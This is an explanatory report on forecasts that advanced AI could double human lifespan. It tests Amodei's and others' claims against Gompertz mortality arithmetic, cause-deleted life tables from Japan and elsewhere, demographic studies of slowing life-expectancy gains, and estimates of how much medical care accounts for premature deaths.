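# How much could superhuman medical AI extend human lifespan?

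## The forecasts, and how length of life is measured

Better medicine, sanitation, food and incomes have roughly doubled the average length of human life since 1900. Several leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and some futurists forecast that advanced AI will produce another gain of that size within a decade or two by finding new treatments far faster than human scientists can. A few forecast that death from ageing will become optional. AI could lengthen life in many ways, from catching cancers that doctors miss to slowing ageing, and the possible gains differ greatly.

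### Measures of length of life

The basic quantity is the death rate, or hazard, which is the chance that a person of a given age dies within a year. If 1,000 people reach their 80th birthday and 50 of them die before their 81st, the death rate at 80 is 5% a year. Among adults, the rate doubles about every eight years of age, a pattern named after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz.

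Life expectancy condenses a whole set of death rates into one number. A statistician takes the rates that a country recorded at every age in one calendar year, imagines 100,000 newborns, and lets those rates thin the group out year by year until nobody remains. The average age at death in this imaginary group is the life expectancy for that year. In symbols, let q(x) be the death rate at age x and l(x) the number still alive at that age. Then l(x+1) = l(x) × (1 − q(x)), and life expectancy at birth is approximately

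0.5 + (l(1) + l(2) + l(3) + …) / l(0)

The half-year comes from assuming that people die, on average, midway between birthdays. If half the newborns of a species die in their first year, half the survivors die in their second, and the rest die in their third, then of 100 newborns, 50 reach age one, 25 reach age two and none reaches three. Life expectancy is therefore 0.5 + (50 + 25)/100, or 1.25 years.

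Demographers call this period life expectancy, because it uses the death rates of a single period. It doesn't predict how long anyone will live, because death rates change over a lifetime. A girl born in 2025 will turn 80 in 2105 and will face the death rates of 2105. Cohort life expectancy is the average age at death of the people born in a given year, and nobody can compute it exactly until they have all died. The two measures differ whenever death rates change. If AI cut death rates sharply in 2035, period life expectancy would jump that year, but the published figure for 2025 would stay the same. People born in 2025 would live longer than that figure suggests, and so would people already in middle age. Official statistics nearly always give the period measure, and "life expectancy" without a label means that one.

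Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any member of a species has been shown to reach. For humans it is 122, the age at which Jeanne Calment died in France in 1997. Life expectancy and maximum lifespan can change independently. For example, a country that prevents infant deaths can raise its life expectancy by decades without changing the maximum.

Healthspan means the years a person lives in good health. The World Health Organization publishes a related average, healthy life expectancy, which discounts years lived with illness or disability. In 2021 the world's healthy life expectancy was 61.9 years by its estimate, and total life expectancy was 71.4 years. A treatment can add more to one than to the other.

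### Where life expectancy stands

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put world life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put US life expectancy at 79.0 years that year, then a record.

American death rates have since fallen again. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), the CDC's provisional report on 2025, counted 3,094,593 deaths. Adjusted for the age mix of the population, the death rate was 689.2 per 100,000 people, 4.6% lower than in 2024, and it fell in every age group. In 2024 the rate fell 3.8% and life expectancy rose 0.6 years, so life expectancy in 2025 was probably between 79.5 and 80 years. Health experts cited the continuing decline in drug overdose deaths as one of the main reasons for the improvement, according to *U.S. Life Expectancy Reaches New Record High in 2025* (Hayden,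 2026).

Japan's life expectancy is close to the highest any country has achieved. In 2025 it was 87.33 years for women and 81.35 for men, up 0.20 and 0.25 years from 2024, according to health ministry figures reported by News On Japan in *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women* (July 2026). Japanese women have had the world's highest life expectancy for 41 years in a row, while Japanese men fell from sixth place to seventh.

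### What the forecasters have said

The most detailed forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In October 2024 he published an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, on what might happen in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. His list of medical predictions ends with a "doubling of the human lifespan" to 150 years. Earlier items include the prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, reductions of 95% or more in both new cancer cases and cancer deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most genetic disease. Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. On that aggressive timeline, he put the whole list 7 to 12 years away, between 2031 and 2036.

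He repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 23, 2025. He argued that if AI can achieve a century of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and if doubling lifespan would otherwise have taken a century, then "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy". He added the condition "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

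Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, forecasts a rate of progress instead of an age. He expects "longevity escape velocity by around 2032", according to the web page *Ray Kurzweil*. Escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Kurzweil supports the date partly with his own case. A recent cholesterol drug has brought his "bad" cholesterol down to 10, and he manages his diabetes with an artificial pancreas that he wears outside his body. He expects AI to bring more such advances, because computers can screen millions of molecules and simulate biological processes that laboratories now test slowly by hand. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) explains that Kurzweil claims death from ageing may become avoidable. He does not claim that people will become immortal, since they would still die of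 accidents, violence and infections.

At a Wall Street Journal technology event in autumn 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman predicted "real significant strides" in biology, health and the curing of diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, or by about May 2028. He also raised the prospect of "death becoming a choice", though he gave no date for it, and added, "All of this is possible." TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reported the remarks on November 5.

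Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, talks about curing disease but doesn't say how many years that would add to human life. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with the help of AI (quoted in VentureBeat). CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports that he thought the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Developing a drug now takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and he thought AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. By February 2026 he was saying that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient" once simulation replaces much of the laboratory work. Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff where he is pursuing this, was then testing cancer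 drugs at the preclinical stage and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026).

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies ageing, advises people to try not to die in the next 10 to 15 years, because they might then live another 50. He discusses this claim in FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*. The futurist Peter Diamandis gives similar advice, with 2030 as the date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, while some demographers doubt that any radical extension of life will come this century. Some people may already be acting on the optimistic view. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, claimed in October 2026 that many AI researchers had taken up smoking because they were so sure that AI would cure cancer. TechSpot reported that he called this a kind of mass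 psychosis.

### Amodei's argument, premise by premise

Amodei is the only one of these forecasters who has set out his reasoning at length, in steps that a reader can check separately. He starts by defining powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, directs experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He stresses that he means a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, not a tool for analysing data.

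1. Powerful AI would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. Amodei estimates that about one such discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that a shortage of talent holds the rate down, and he gives three reasons. The same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which points to skill over luck. Many discoveries could have come years sooner: biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. And successful projects often began as small, neglected ones, so money was not the main ingredient. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them in parallel.

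2. Five to ten years would therefore bring 50 to 100 years of progress. This is the tenfold rate multiplied by the time, and Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He stops short of a hundredfold rate because some experiments must follow others and each takes time. Clinical trials, in his view, need not break the schedule. They are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so that researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Drugs with large effects move faster, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He allows about a year from end to end for a drug that works very well.

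3. A century of progress would double life expectancy. It rose from about 40 years to about 75 in the twentieth century, so a second doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". Amodei grants that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing the mostly childhood deaths that medicine conquered in the last century. He relies on the trend anyway, on the ground that smooth trends in complex matters always add up from very dissimilar parts, and that scientists would probably find a way to continue this one.

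4. Biology permits lives that long. Amodei points to drugs that already raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50% with limited ill effects, and to turtles that live 200 years. What researchers most need, he guesses, is a reliable biomarker of human ageing, meaning a measurement that goes on tracking ageing even after researchers start choosing drugs for their effect on it. With one, they could test a drug against ageing without waiting decades for people to die.

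5. Once good drugs exist, people get them. Safety rules and public fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Medicine has a better record, Amodei argues: developing a drug is cumbersome, but doctors and patients generally use it once it is there.

The premises about discovery and compression imply fast progress, but the predicted length of life comes from the twentieth-century trend. The rats and turtles are evidence against the objection that nature forbids the result, and the premise about deployment is needed because new drugs prevent deaths only once people receive them. The argument also switches measures, because the rise from 40 to 75 is in life expectancy, whereas the evidence from rats and turtles concerns maximum lifespan. Read as life expectancy, the conclusion is a gain of 75 years in 5 to 10 years, or 7.5 to 15 years of life expectancy per calendar year.

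Amodei says that his list rests on no rigorous methodology and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. In biology, he expects the first three to matter most at the start and human constraints to matter later, during clinical trials. Cells and animals take time to grow, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades, so a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence can't shorten.

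He also expects some diseases to remain, possibly including rare and difficult cancers and drug-resistant hospital infections that keep evolving. The damage in people who already have Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he worries that some people will refuse the new treatments, as some now refuse vaccines. He hopes that a lifespan of 150 would give most people now alive enough time to reach escape velocity, but adds there is no guarantee this is biologically possible. PYMNTS reported that at Davos he named the physical world and slow human institutions as the two main hurdles, and gave drugs waiting on trials and regulatory approval as an example.

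Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years and not yet know it. Someone who is 80 when the treatments arrive would need another 70 years to reach 150. In the meantime, statisticians could see death rates fall sharply among people in their seventies, eighties and nineties, but they could not observe a death rate at 130 because nobody would be that old. Any published life expectancy of 150 would rest on a guess about death rates at ages nobody had reached.

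### Clinical AI and research AI

The word "AI" in these forecasts can cover two abilities with very different effects on length of life. Superhuman clinical AI diagnoses patients and chooses among existing treatments better than the best doctors. Superhuman research AI does biomedical research better than the best scientists, and so can invent new treatments. One system might have both abilities, but the limits on them differ. Clinical AI could find a 55-year-old man's unnoticed high blood pressure and prescribe a cheap drug that has been on sale for decades. If a woman's pancreatic cancer had spread to her liver, clinical AI could diagnose it correctly and pick the best available chemotherapy, but she would very probably still die of it, because saving her would take a treatment that nobody has invented.

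Amodei, Kurzweil and Hassabis all base their forecasts on AI that does research. Evidence that a chatbot diagnoses patients better than physicians do is therefore little support for a lifespan of 150. Similarly, a new AI-designed drug is of little use for estimating how many patients today's doctors misdiagnose.

Between them, the two abilities could lower death rates by five routes:

- fewer missed diagnoses, so that patients who are already ill get the right treatment;
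- earlier detection, so that doctors find disease before it causes symptoms;
- wider use of known treatments, such as blood pressure drugs, among the many people who would benefit and do not take them;
- new treatments for particular diseases;
- slower ageing, which would lower the death rate from most diseases at once.

Clinical AI would extend life by catching missed diagnoses, detecting disease earlier and getting known treatments to more people. Developing new treatments and slowing ageing would require research AI, which could also invent better tests for detecting disease earlier.

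People who study AI disagree about whether and when either kind of AI will arrive. The rest of this report assumes that both kinds do, and considers how far and how soon each of the five routes could then lower death rates, and how many years of life that would add.

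## How lower death rates turn into extra years of life

All five routes work by lowering death rates, so a forecast in years of life requires converting lower death rates into added years. For adults, one short formula can do most of this conversion because their death rates rise so regularly with age. Halving the chance of dying at every age adds less than eight years to life expectancy, a smaller gain than most people expect.

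### The Gompertz law

Gompertz's regularity is a formula with two constants:

death rate at age x = a × exp(b × x)

Here exp(y) means 2.718 raised to the power y. The constant a sets the general level of death rates, and b sets how steeply they rise with age. Better care or a cure for one disease mostly lowers a, while a treatment that slowed ageing would lower b.

In the newest American figures, *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), the chance of dying within a year is 0.39% for a 50-year-old and 13.8% for a 90-year-old, a 35-fold rise in 40 years. The natural logarithm of 35, divided by 40, is 0.089, so b is about 0.09. At that value the death rate grows by roughly 9% with each year of age and doubles every 7.7 years.

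### Converting a cut in death rates into years

Suppose that better medicine cuts the death rate at every adult age by a fraction f. The new rate is (1 − f) × a × exp(bx). Since 1 − f is the same number as exp(ln(1 − f)), the cut can move inside the exponent:

(1 − f) × a × exp(bx) = a × exp(b(x − Δ)), where Δ = −ln(1 − f)/b

The right-hand side is the old formula with x − Δ in place of x, so a person aged x has the death rate that people Δ years younger used to have. If f is 50%, Δ is 7.7 years, and a 70-year-old has the death rate that a 62-year-old used to have. The same shift applies at every adult age, so the whole distribution of deaths moves Δ years later and life expectancy rises by about Δ.

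| Cut in death rates at every age | Years added, by the formula | Years added, recalculated from the 2024 US life table |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 25.6 | – |
| 99% | 51.2 | – |
| 99.82% | 70 | – |

The last column is a check that doesn't use the Gompertz formula. It lowers the death rate at each age in the table from Arias and colleagues, then calculates how long the imaginary group of newborns would live at the new rates. The two methods agree closely for cuts of up to 50%. For larger cuts the check doesn't work, because the table stops at age 100 and most of the group would live past that.

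Raising US life expectancy by 70 years, from 79 to about 150, requires cutting death rates at every age by about 99.8%, or from 550 deaths to one. A 90-year-old's chance of dying within the year would fall from 13.8% to about 0.03%, the risk an American 14-year-old faces today.

By the same formula, if death rates at every age fall by a steady r per year, life expectancy rises by about r/b years per year. A fall of 1.5% a year adds two months of life expectancy annually, and a fall of 2.25% adds three. Escape velocity, where life expectancy rises by a full year every year, would require death rates to fall by about 9% every year. In 2025, an unusually good year, the American rate fell 4.6%. Amodei's doubling, at its slowest, would add 75 years of life expectancy in ten years, which would require death rates at every age to halve each year.

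### Where the rule goes wrong

The constant b is only an average. In the American table the death rate takes about 9.5 years to double for people in their sixties and about six years for people in their eighties. A given cut in death rates adds less time when the rate climbs faster. Older people also have fewer years left in which to benefit. Halving all death rates from now on would add 7.8 years to the life expectancy of a newborn, 5.5 years to that of a 65-year-old and 4.0 years to that of an 80-year-old.

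Young adults' death rates do not fit the Gompertz curve. Extending the curve back from age 50 gives a 20-year-old a 0.026% annual risk of death, but the actual American figure is 0.071%, because accidents, overdoses, suicide and violence kill people at that age far more often than disease does. Doctors and drug discovery programmes cannot prevent most of those deaths, which would become the main limit on lifespan once medicine had dealt with other causes. Even so, people who kept a 20-year-old's risk for life would live about 1,400 years on average, a figure Bostrom has also used.

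Real declines in death rates also vary by age. The American death rate dropped 3.8% in 2024, and life expectancy rose by 0.6 years, more than the 0.43 years expected from the rule. Arias and colleagues attributed 45% of the improvement to fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, which include most drug overdoses. Many of the people who die this way are young or middle-aged and would otherwise have lived for decades, so preventing their deaths adds more to life expectancy. The rule overestimates the gain from a treatment that helps only the very old.

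For small and moderate cuts in death rates, these corrections range from a fraction of a year to a few years. For a 99% cut, the formula extrapolates to ages for which there is very little evidence, since only 2.1% of Americans would reach 100 at 2024 death rates.

### What curing one disease would add

Most medical advances target particular diseases. Demographers calculate how much a complete cure for one disease would add to life expectancy by building a cause-deleted life table. They take the death rate at each age, subtract the part due to the disease, and apply the remaining rates to the imaginary newborns. If 1.8% of 70-year-olds die in a year and a third of those deaths are from cancer, the cancer-deleted rate at 70 is 1.2%. The gain from the cure is life expectancy under the reduced rates minus ordinary life expectancy.

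The gains are modest because the people the cure saves still face heart disease, stroke, dementia and every other cause of death, which demographers call competing risks.

The newest official figures come from the 2025 life tables of Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare:

| Cause of death removed | Years added, men | Years added, women |
|---|---|---|
| All cancer | 3.07 | 2.66 |
| Heart disease | 1.36 | 1.08 |
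| Stroke | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Cancer, heart disease and stroke together | 5.84 | 4.77 |
| Old age, with no more specific cause | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| Suicide | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Accidents | 0.39 | 0.26 |

About a quarter of Japanese men die of cancer. A perfect cure would give each of those men an extra 12 years on average, which is three years when averaged over all men. A Japanese woman who now dies of heart disease would gain only seven or eight years if it were cured, because she is usually very old by then. The Gompertz rule is nearly right for men's cancer. It gives a gain of 3.3 years from removing 25.4% of deaths at every age, and the figure in the table is 3.07. For women's heart disease, the rule overestimates the gain, giving 1.7 years when the true figure is 1.08, because it assumes that the disease causes the same share of deaths at every age.

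Even the disappearance of all three major killers would bring Japanese women only to about 92 years and Japanese men to about 87.

Eliminating several causes of death together adds more years than the sum of the gains from eliminating each alone. For men, the separate gains from cancer, heart disease and stroke sum to 5.07 years, but removing all three at once adds 5.84. The ministry explains that when cancer alone disappears, some of the people it would have killed die of heart disease or stroke instead, which can't happen when all three disappear. This somewhat favours the forecasters, because each further cure adds more years than it would have alone. Under the Gompertz rule, if four diseases each cause a quarter of all deaths, curing the first adds 3.2 years and curing the third adds 7.7.

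In other countries, the gains differ because different diseases are common. Using Dutch death rates for 2009, Grootjans-van Kampen, Engelfriet and van Baal (2014), in *Disease Prevention*, estimated that eliminating cancer would add 4.1 years for men and 3.6 for women, while eliminating all cardiovascular disease would add 3.0 and 2.9. In China, where stroke and heart disease kill many more people, eliminating cardiovascular disease would have added 8.13 years in 2019 and eliminating cancer 2.68, according to *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019*. The Japanese ministry publishes separate figures for heart disease, stroke, aortic aneurysm and high blood pressure, but no combined figure for cardiovascular disease. The separate figures add up to 2.2 years for men and 1.8 for women, and eliminating all four together would add slightly more.

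A cure adds less to life expectancy as ordinary medicine improves. A Dutch study from about two decades earlier found that removing circulatory disease would raise men's life expectancy by 7.1%, but by 2009 the gain was 3.9%. Grootjans-van Kampen and colleagues point out that doctors had become much better at keeping heart patients alive, so a perfect cure would add less. The gain is also shrinking in Japan. Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare figures show that removing cancer, heart disease and stroke together would have added 6.49 years to men's life expectancy in 2021 and 5.84 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of Japanese deaths that doctors attributed to old age rose.

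All these tables imagine a cure that arrives at once and works for everybody. Naik and Adamic (2020), in *Life expectancy improvement for multiple cure distributions*, offer a way to relax this. They subtract the disease's death rate in proportion to the probability that a cure exists by then. If h(t) is a person's total death rate t years from now, h₁(t) the part due to cancer, and F(t) the probability that scientists have found a cure by that time, the expected rate is

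h(t) − F(t) × h₁(t)

If there is a 60% chance of a cure for cancer by 2040, a forecaster would cut the cancer death rate for 2040 by 60%, with smaller cuts in earlier years and larger ones in later years. The timing matters for people who are already old, because they may die before the cure comes.

### People saved from one disease often die sooner of another

A cause-deleted table is usually calculated by assuming that causes of death are independent. It treats a woman saved from breast cancer as if she then had the same chance of dying as any other woman her age. This is doubtful because diseases share causes and because medicine often saves people without restoring them to full health. A smoker who avoids lung cancer, for example, still has a higher risk of heart disease, and a patient may survive a heart attack with permanently weakened heart muscle.

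Ebeling, Meyer and Modig (2020), in *The rise in the number of long-term survivors from different diseases*, used Swedish registers to follow every resident over 60 from 1994 to 2016. They studied five conditions separately: heart attack, stroke, hip fracture, colon cancer and, in women, breast cancer. For each condition, they divided people into those with a recent diagnosis, long-term survivors, and those who had never had it. Long-term survivors were more than three years past the event, or more than five for the cancers.

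In 2016, long-term survivors of a heart attack accounted for 7.7% of the years lived by Swedish men over 60, but 16.1% of the deaths. Some of that difference is probably because long-term survivors tend to be older than other men over 60. Ebeling and colleagues also used death rates at each age to work out how the growing number of survivors had affected life expectancy.

Remaining life expectancy at 60 rose by 3.36 years for men and 1.93 for women over the period. Better survival after heart attacks contributed 1.61 of those years for men and 0.93 for women, close to half of each total. Better survival with breast cancer added 0.36 years to women's life expectancy, but the growing share of women with a history of the disease reduced it by 0.15. For colon cancer, the gain was 0.13 years and the loss 0.08. For stroke in men, the loss was much smaller relative to the gain, about 0.13 years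 against 0.96. Men also gained slightly because fewer were having heart attacks.

The losses are fractions of a year, and Ebeling and colleagues describe the overall effect as small. They also ignored the overlap between diseases, so someone with both a stroke and a cancer appears in two of their analyses. The proportions are still useful for forecasting. When treatment keeps people alive with a disease, cause-deleted tables can overstate the gain, by a little for some diseases and by nearly half for others. Preventing the disease avoids most of this loss, except where the same habits or genes lead to several illnesses.

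### Is a second doubling "on trend"?

Life expectancy rose by 35 years in the twentieth century, and another 35 would take it from 75 to 110. Amodei's third premise is that another century of progress would double it again, to 150. The simplest problem with this premise is that it requires life expectancy to grow by multiplication, and the historical record looks much more like steady addition.

The second difficulty is the ages at which the 35 years were gained. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) splits the gains in cohort life expectancy by age for Switzerland, one of the longest-lived countries. Between the cohorts born in 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years with each birth year. Lower death rates among children under five accounted for 0.24 years of that, nearly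 half. All ages under 20 together accounted for 58%, and ages over 60 for about a fifth.

Preventing a child's death adds far more to average lifespan than preventing an old person's. At current American death rates, a newborn can expect to live 79 more years and an 85-year-old 6.7, so preventing one death at birth adds as many years as preventing about twelve at 85. Vaccines, clean water, antibiotics and better food saved enormous numbers of children, and rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent. At 2024 death rates, 98,950 of every 100,000 American babies would reach age 20.

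Life tables show how much life expectancy would rise if nobody died before a given age. If no American died before 20, life expectancy would be 79.7 years instead of 79.0. If none died before 50, it would be 82.0. Preventing every death before 65, including those from car crashes, overdoses and cancer, would raise it to 84.7, which is still lower than the current life expectancy of Japanese women. If everyone survived to 100 and then faced today's death rates for centenarians, it would be 102.2.

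Nearly all of the gap between 79 and 150 therefore lies at ages where medicine has made the least difference so far. Even adding another 35 years, as the last century did, would require cutting adult death rates by about 96%. The trend might continue, as Amodei expects, but the gains would have to come from new sources because the mechanism that produced most of the earlier ones can't produce them. The case for 150 depends on what AI could do about ageing and the diseases of old age.

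### The argument over the slowdown

Demographers disagree about whether even the ordinary rate of progress will last. Jay Olshansky, a long-standing sceptic, and colleagues make the pessimistic case in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest lives (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), plus Hong Kong and the United States. They calculated how fast life expectancy was rising, how evenly deaths were spread across ages, and what share of people would reach 100.

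Gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990. Deaths are now concentrated at high ages, and a given percentage fall in death rates adds less life than it used to. Olshansky and colleagues concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men this century. In the United States, it is 3.0% for women and 1.2% for men. An American woman's chance of reaching 100 would rise to 15% if women's death rates fell by 46% at every age, which would add roughly seven years to their life expectancy by the Gompertz rule.

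The study's conclusion assumes that nobody finds a way to slow biological ageing markedly, but Amodei and Kurzweil predict that AI will help to do this. The study is good evidence that current medicine won't produce very long lives, but weak evidence about medicine that doesn't exist yet.

Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast the remaining death rates of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that pace had continued, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average. Under all six methods, the forecast rise was slower, at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, or 37% to 52% below the old pace, and no cohort was forecast to reach an average of 100.

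Forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already on record. For the leading country, the worst method underestimated lifespan by 2.37 years. Its main forecast showed a slowdown of 3.01 years, so past bias could account for 79% of the apparent slowdown. For the best method, the share was 13%. The size of the slowdown is therefore quite uncertain, but it comes mainly from recorded death rates rather than forecasts. In Switzerland, 54% of it comes from ages under five and 70% from ages under 20, which everyone in the study had already passed.

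They also supposed that death rates would fall twice as fast as they had forecast. The Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, well short of the earlier 0.52, and nearly all the improvement came from people over 60. This tests ordinary progress more severely than it tests the AI forecasts, in which biology advances ten times as fast. Methods that extend past death rates can't predict an abrupt cure, which Naik and Adamic call a "cure shock". Andrade and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they mention medical breakthroughs.

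Regional data give the optimists some support. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compiles death rates from 1992 to 2019 for 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, with about 400 million inhabitants. Until about 2005, life expectancy rose by roughly three and a half months a year for men and two and a half for women, and the regions with the lowest life expectancy were catching up. By 2018–19 the annual gains had shrunk to about two months for men and one month for women.

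Most of that slowdown happened in regions that were already behind. In the bottom tenth of regions, men's annual gain fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s, while in the top tenth it fell only from 90 days to 77. Bonnet and colleagues take the steady progress in the leading regions as evidence that life expectancy has not reached a limit. Progress there was less steady for women, whose annual gain fell by about a quarter, from 60 days to 44.

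A European woman's chance of dying between 55 and 74 fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. Among people aged 75 to 84, progress stayed close to 1.5% a year over the same period. If a biological ceiling had caused the slowdown, progress should have slowed first among the oldest people. Smoking, drinking, poor diet and uneven medical care do much of their damage in late middle age, and the leading regions, such as northern Italy and Switzerland, kept improving at those ages. So part of the recent slowdown is probably reversible with medicine and habits that already exist.

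Optimists reply mainly by pointing to the historical record. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, took the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year and found that it had risen steadily by three months a year for 160 years. During that time, life expectancy repeatedly passed limits that experts had proposed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years, which women of European descent in New Zealand had already passed. Olshansky and two colleagues argued in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85. Japanese women reached 85 in the early 2000s, although the average for Japanese men and women together is still about 84. Bonnet and colleagues recall that in the 1960s, too, many people thought progress was over once infectious disease was under control. Deaths from heart disease and stroke then began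 to fall steeply.

This is a good reason to distrust any claimed maximum, but a weaker reason to expect 150. At three months a year, record life expectancy would rise by 25 years in a century, from 87 to about 112. The faster cohort trend comes close to Amodei's figure, since another century at 0.46 years per birth year would give people born in 2080 an average lifespan of 146 years. But they would reach that age in 2226, so the projection assumes two more centuries of progress.

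Record life expectancy has lately fallen behind Oeppen and Vaupel's trend of three months a year. Japanese women held the record in both 2000, at 84.6 years, and 2025, at 87.33 (The Star, *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings*, 2026). That is a gain of 2.7 years, whereas the trend would have added more than six. COVID-19 accounts for some of the shortfall. To return to the old pace, death rates among the old would have to fall by about 2.25% a year. Among Western Europeans aged 75 to 84, they fell by 1.4% a year in the 2010s.

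## How much medical care, behaviour and environment each account for

Death rates depend on smoking, air pollution, car safety and poverty as well as medicine, so a forecast for better medicine depends on what share of early deaths medicine can prevent. Many health researchers say that shortfalls in medical care account for about 10% of premature deaths, usually defined as deaths before 65 or 75. If so, giving everyone an excellent doctor would add little to life expectancy. But economists who studied the rise in US life expectancy between 1990 and 2015 credited medicine with about half of it.

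### Where the 10% came from

The idea that medicine matters less than people think became influential in the 1970s. The epidemiologist Thomas McKeown argued that medical care had contributed little to the long decline in British death rates. In 1974 the Canadian government's Lalonde report argued that most future gains would come from lifestyle, environment and a better knowledge of human biology. Frank (2025), who recounts this history in *The bio-psycho-social determinants of health*, thinks McKeown was essentially right about the medicine of that earlier period, but that we can learn little from his work about modern medicine.

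In 2002 the health researchers McGinnis, Williams-Russo and Knickman attributed 40% of early deaths in the United States to behaviour, 30% to genes, 15% to social circumstances, 10% to shortfalls in medical care and 5% to the environment. Steven Schroeder repeated the figures in a widely cited 2007 lecture, and most talks on the social causes of illness now include them.

The 10% figure is the best known in the field, but nobody can check the calculations behind it. Kaplan and Milstein (2019), in *Contributions of Health Care to Longevity*, tried to trace it to its source. The 2002 article doesn't show how the figure was calculated. It cites an analysis by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which suggested that better health care could prevent 10 to 15% of premature deaths. An earlier article by McGinnis and Foege, from 1993, contains no estimate of its own for medical care.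 It mentions a report from the Carter Center, a charity, that attributed 7% of deaths before 65 to lack of primary care, but the Carter Center did not publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation.

### Four ways of measuring the share

Kaplan and Milstein then compared this estimate with three others that used different data.

| Method | What the researchers compared | Medical care | Behaviour |
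|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis and Schroeder | US deaths with and without each risk factor | 7–10% | 40% |
| Wennberg and colleagues | Death rates over age 65 in 306 US regions | 5–17% | 65% |
| Park and colleagues | Health in 2,996 US counties | 7–17% | 16–29% |
| RAND experiment | Families who paid more or less for care | 0–10% | not estimated |

McGinnis and Foege used attributable fractions. An attributable fraction is the share of deaths that would not have happened if nobody had been exposed to a risk. If a proportion p of people have a risk factor that multiplies their death rate by R, the fraction is

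p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

If 20% of people smoke, and smokers die of some disease at 11 times the rate of other people, smoking accounts for 2/3 of deaths from it. McGinnis and Foege made this calculation for each leading cause of death and added up the results. They attributed 400,000 American deaths a year to smoking, 300,000 to diet and inactivity, and 100,000 to alcohol. The method works well for smoking, but it was never really applied to medical care. The figure for medical care came from the reports that Kaplan and Milstein traced.

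Wennberg and colleagues used data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to test how well various factors predict regional death rates. An index of the diagnoses in each region predicted only about 5% of the variation, after adjustment for age, sex and race. An index of smoking, obesity, strokes, hip fractures and self-reported health problems predicted 65%. Kaplan and Milstein treat the first index as medical care and the second as behaviour, but these labels fit poorly, because the first counts diagnoses rather than treatments and the second includes strokes, which would raise a region's death rate whatever its residents' habits. Wennberg's research also provides more direct evidence on medical care, since it found that people did not live longer in regions that spent more on care, even after adjustment for how ill they were.

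Park and colleagues used a similar approach on counties, with an outcome that gave equal weight to early death and to poor health. They attributed 45.6% of the variation to social and economic factors, 28.9% to behaviour, 17.2% to care and 8.3% to the physical environment. These add up to 100% only because the researchers divided up the part of the variation that their model could explain, which was 54%. Scaling the shares down accordingly, as the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger recommended, gives about 16% for behaviour and 9% for care. (Kaplan and Milstein list the lower figure for care as 7%.)

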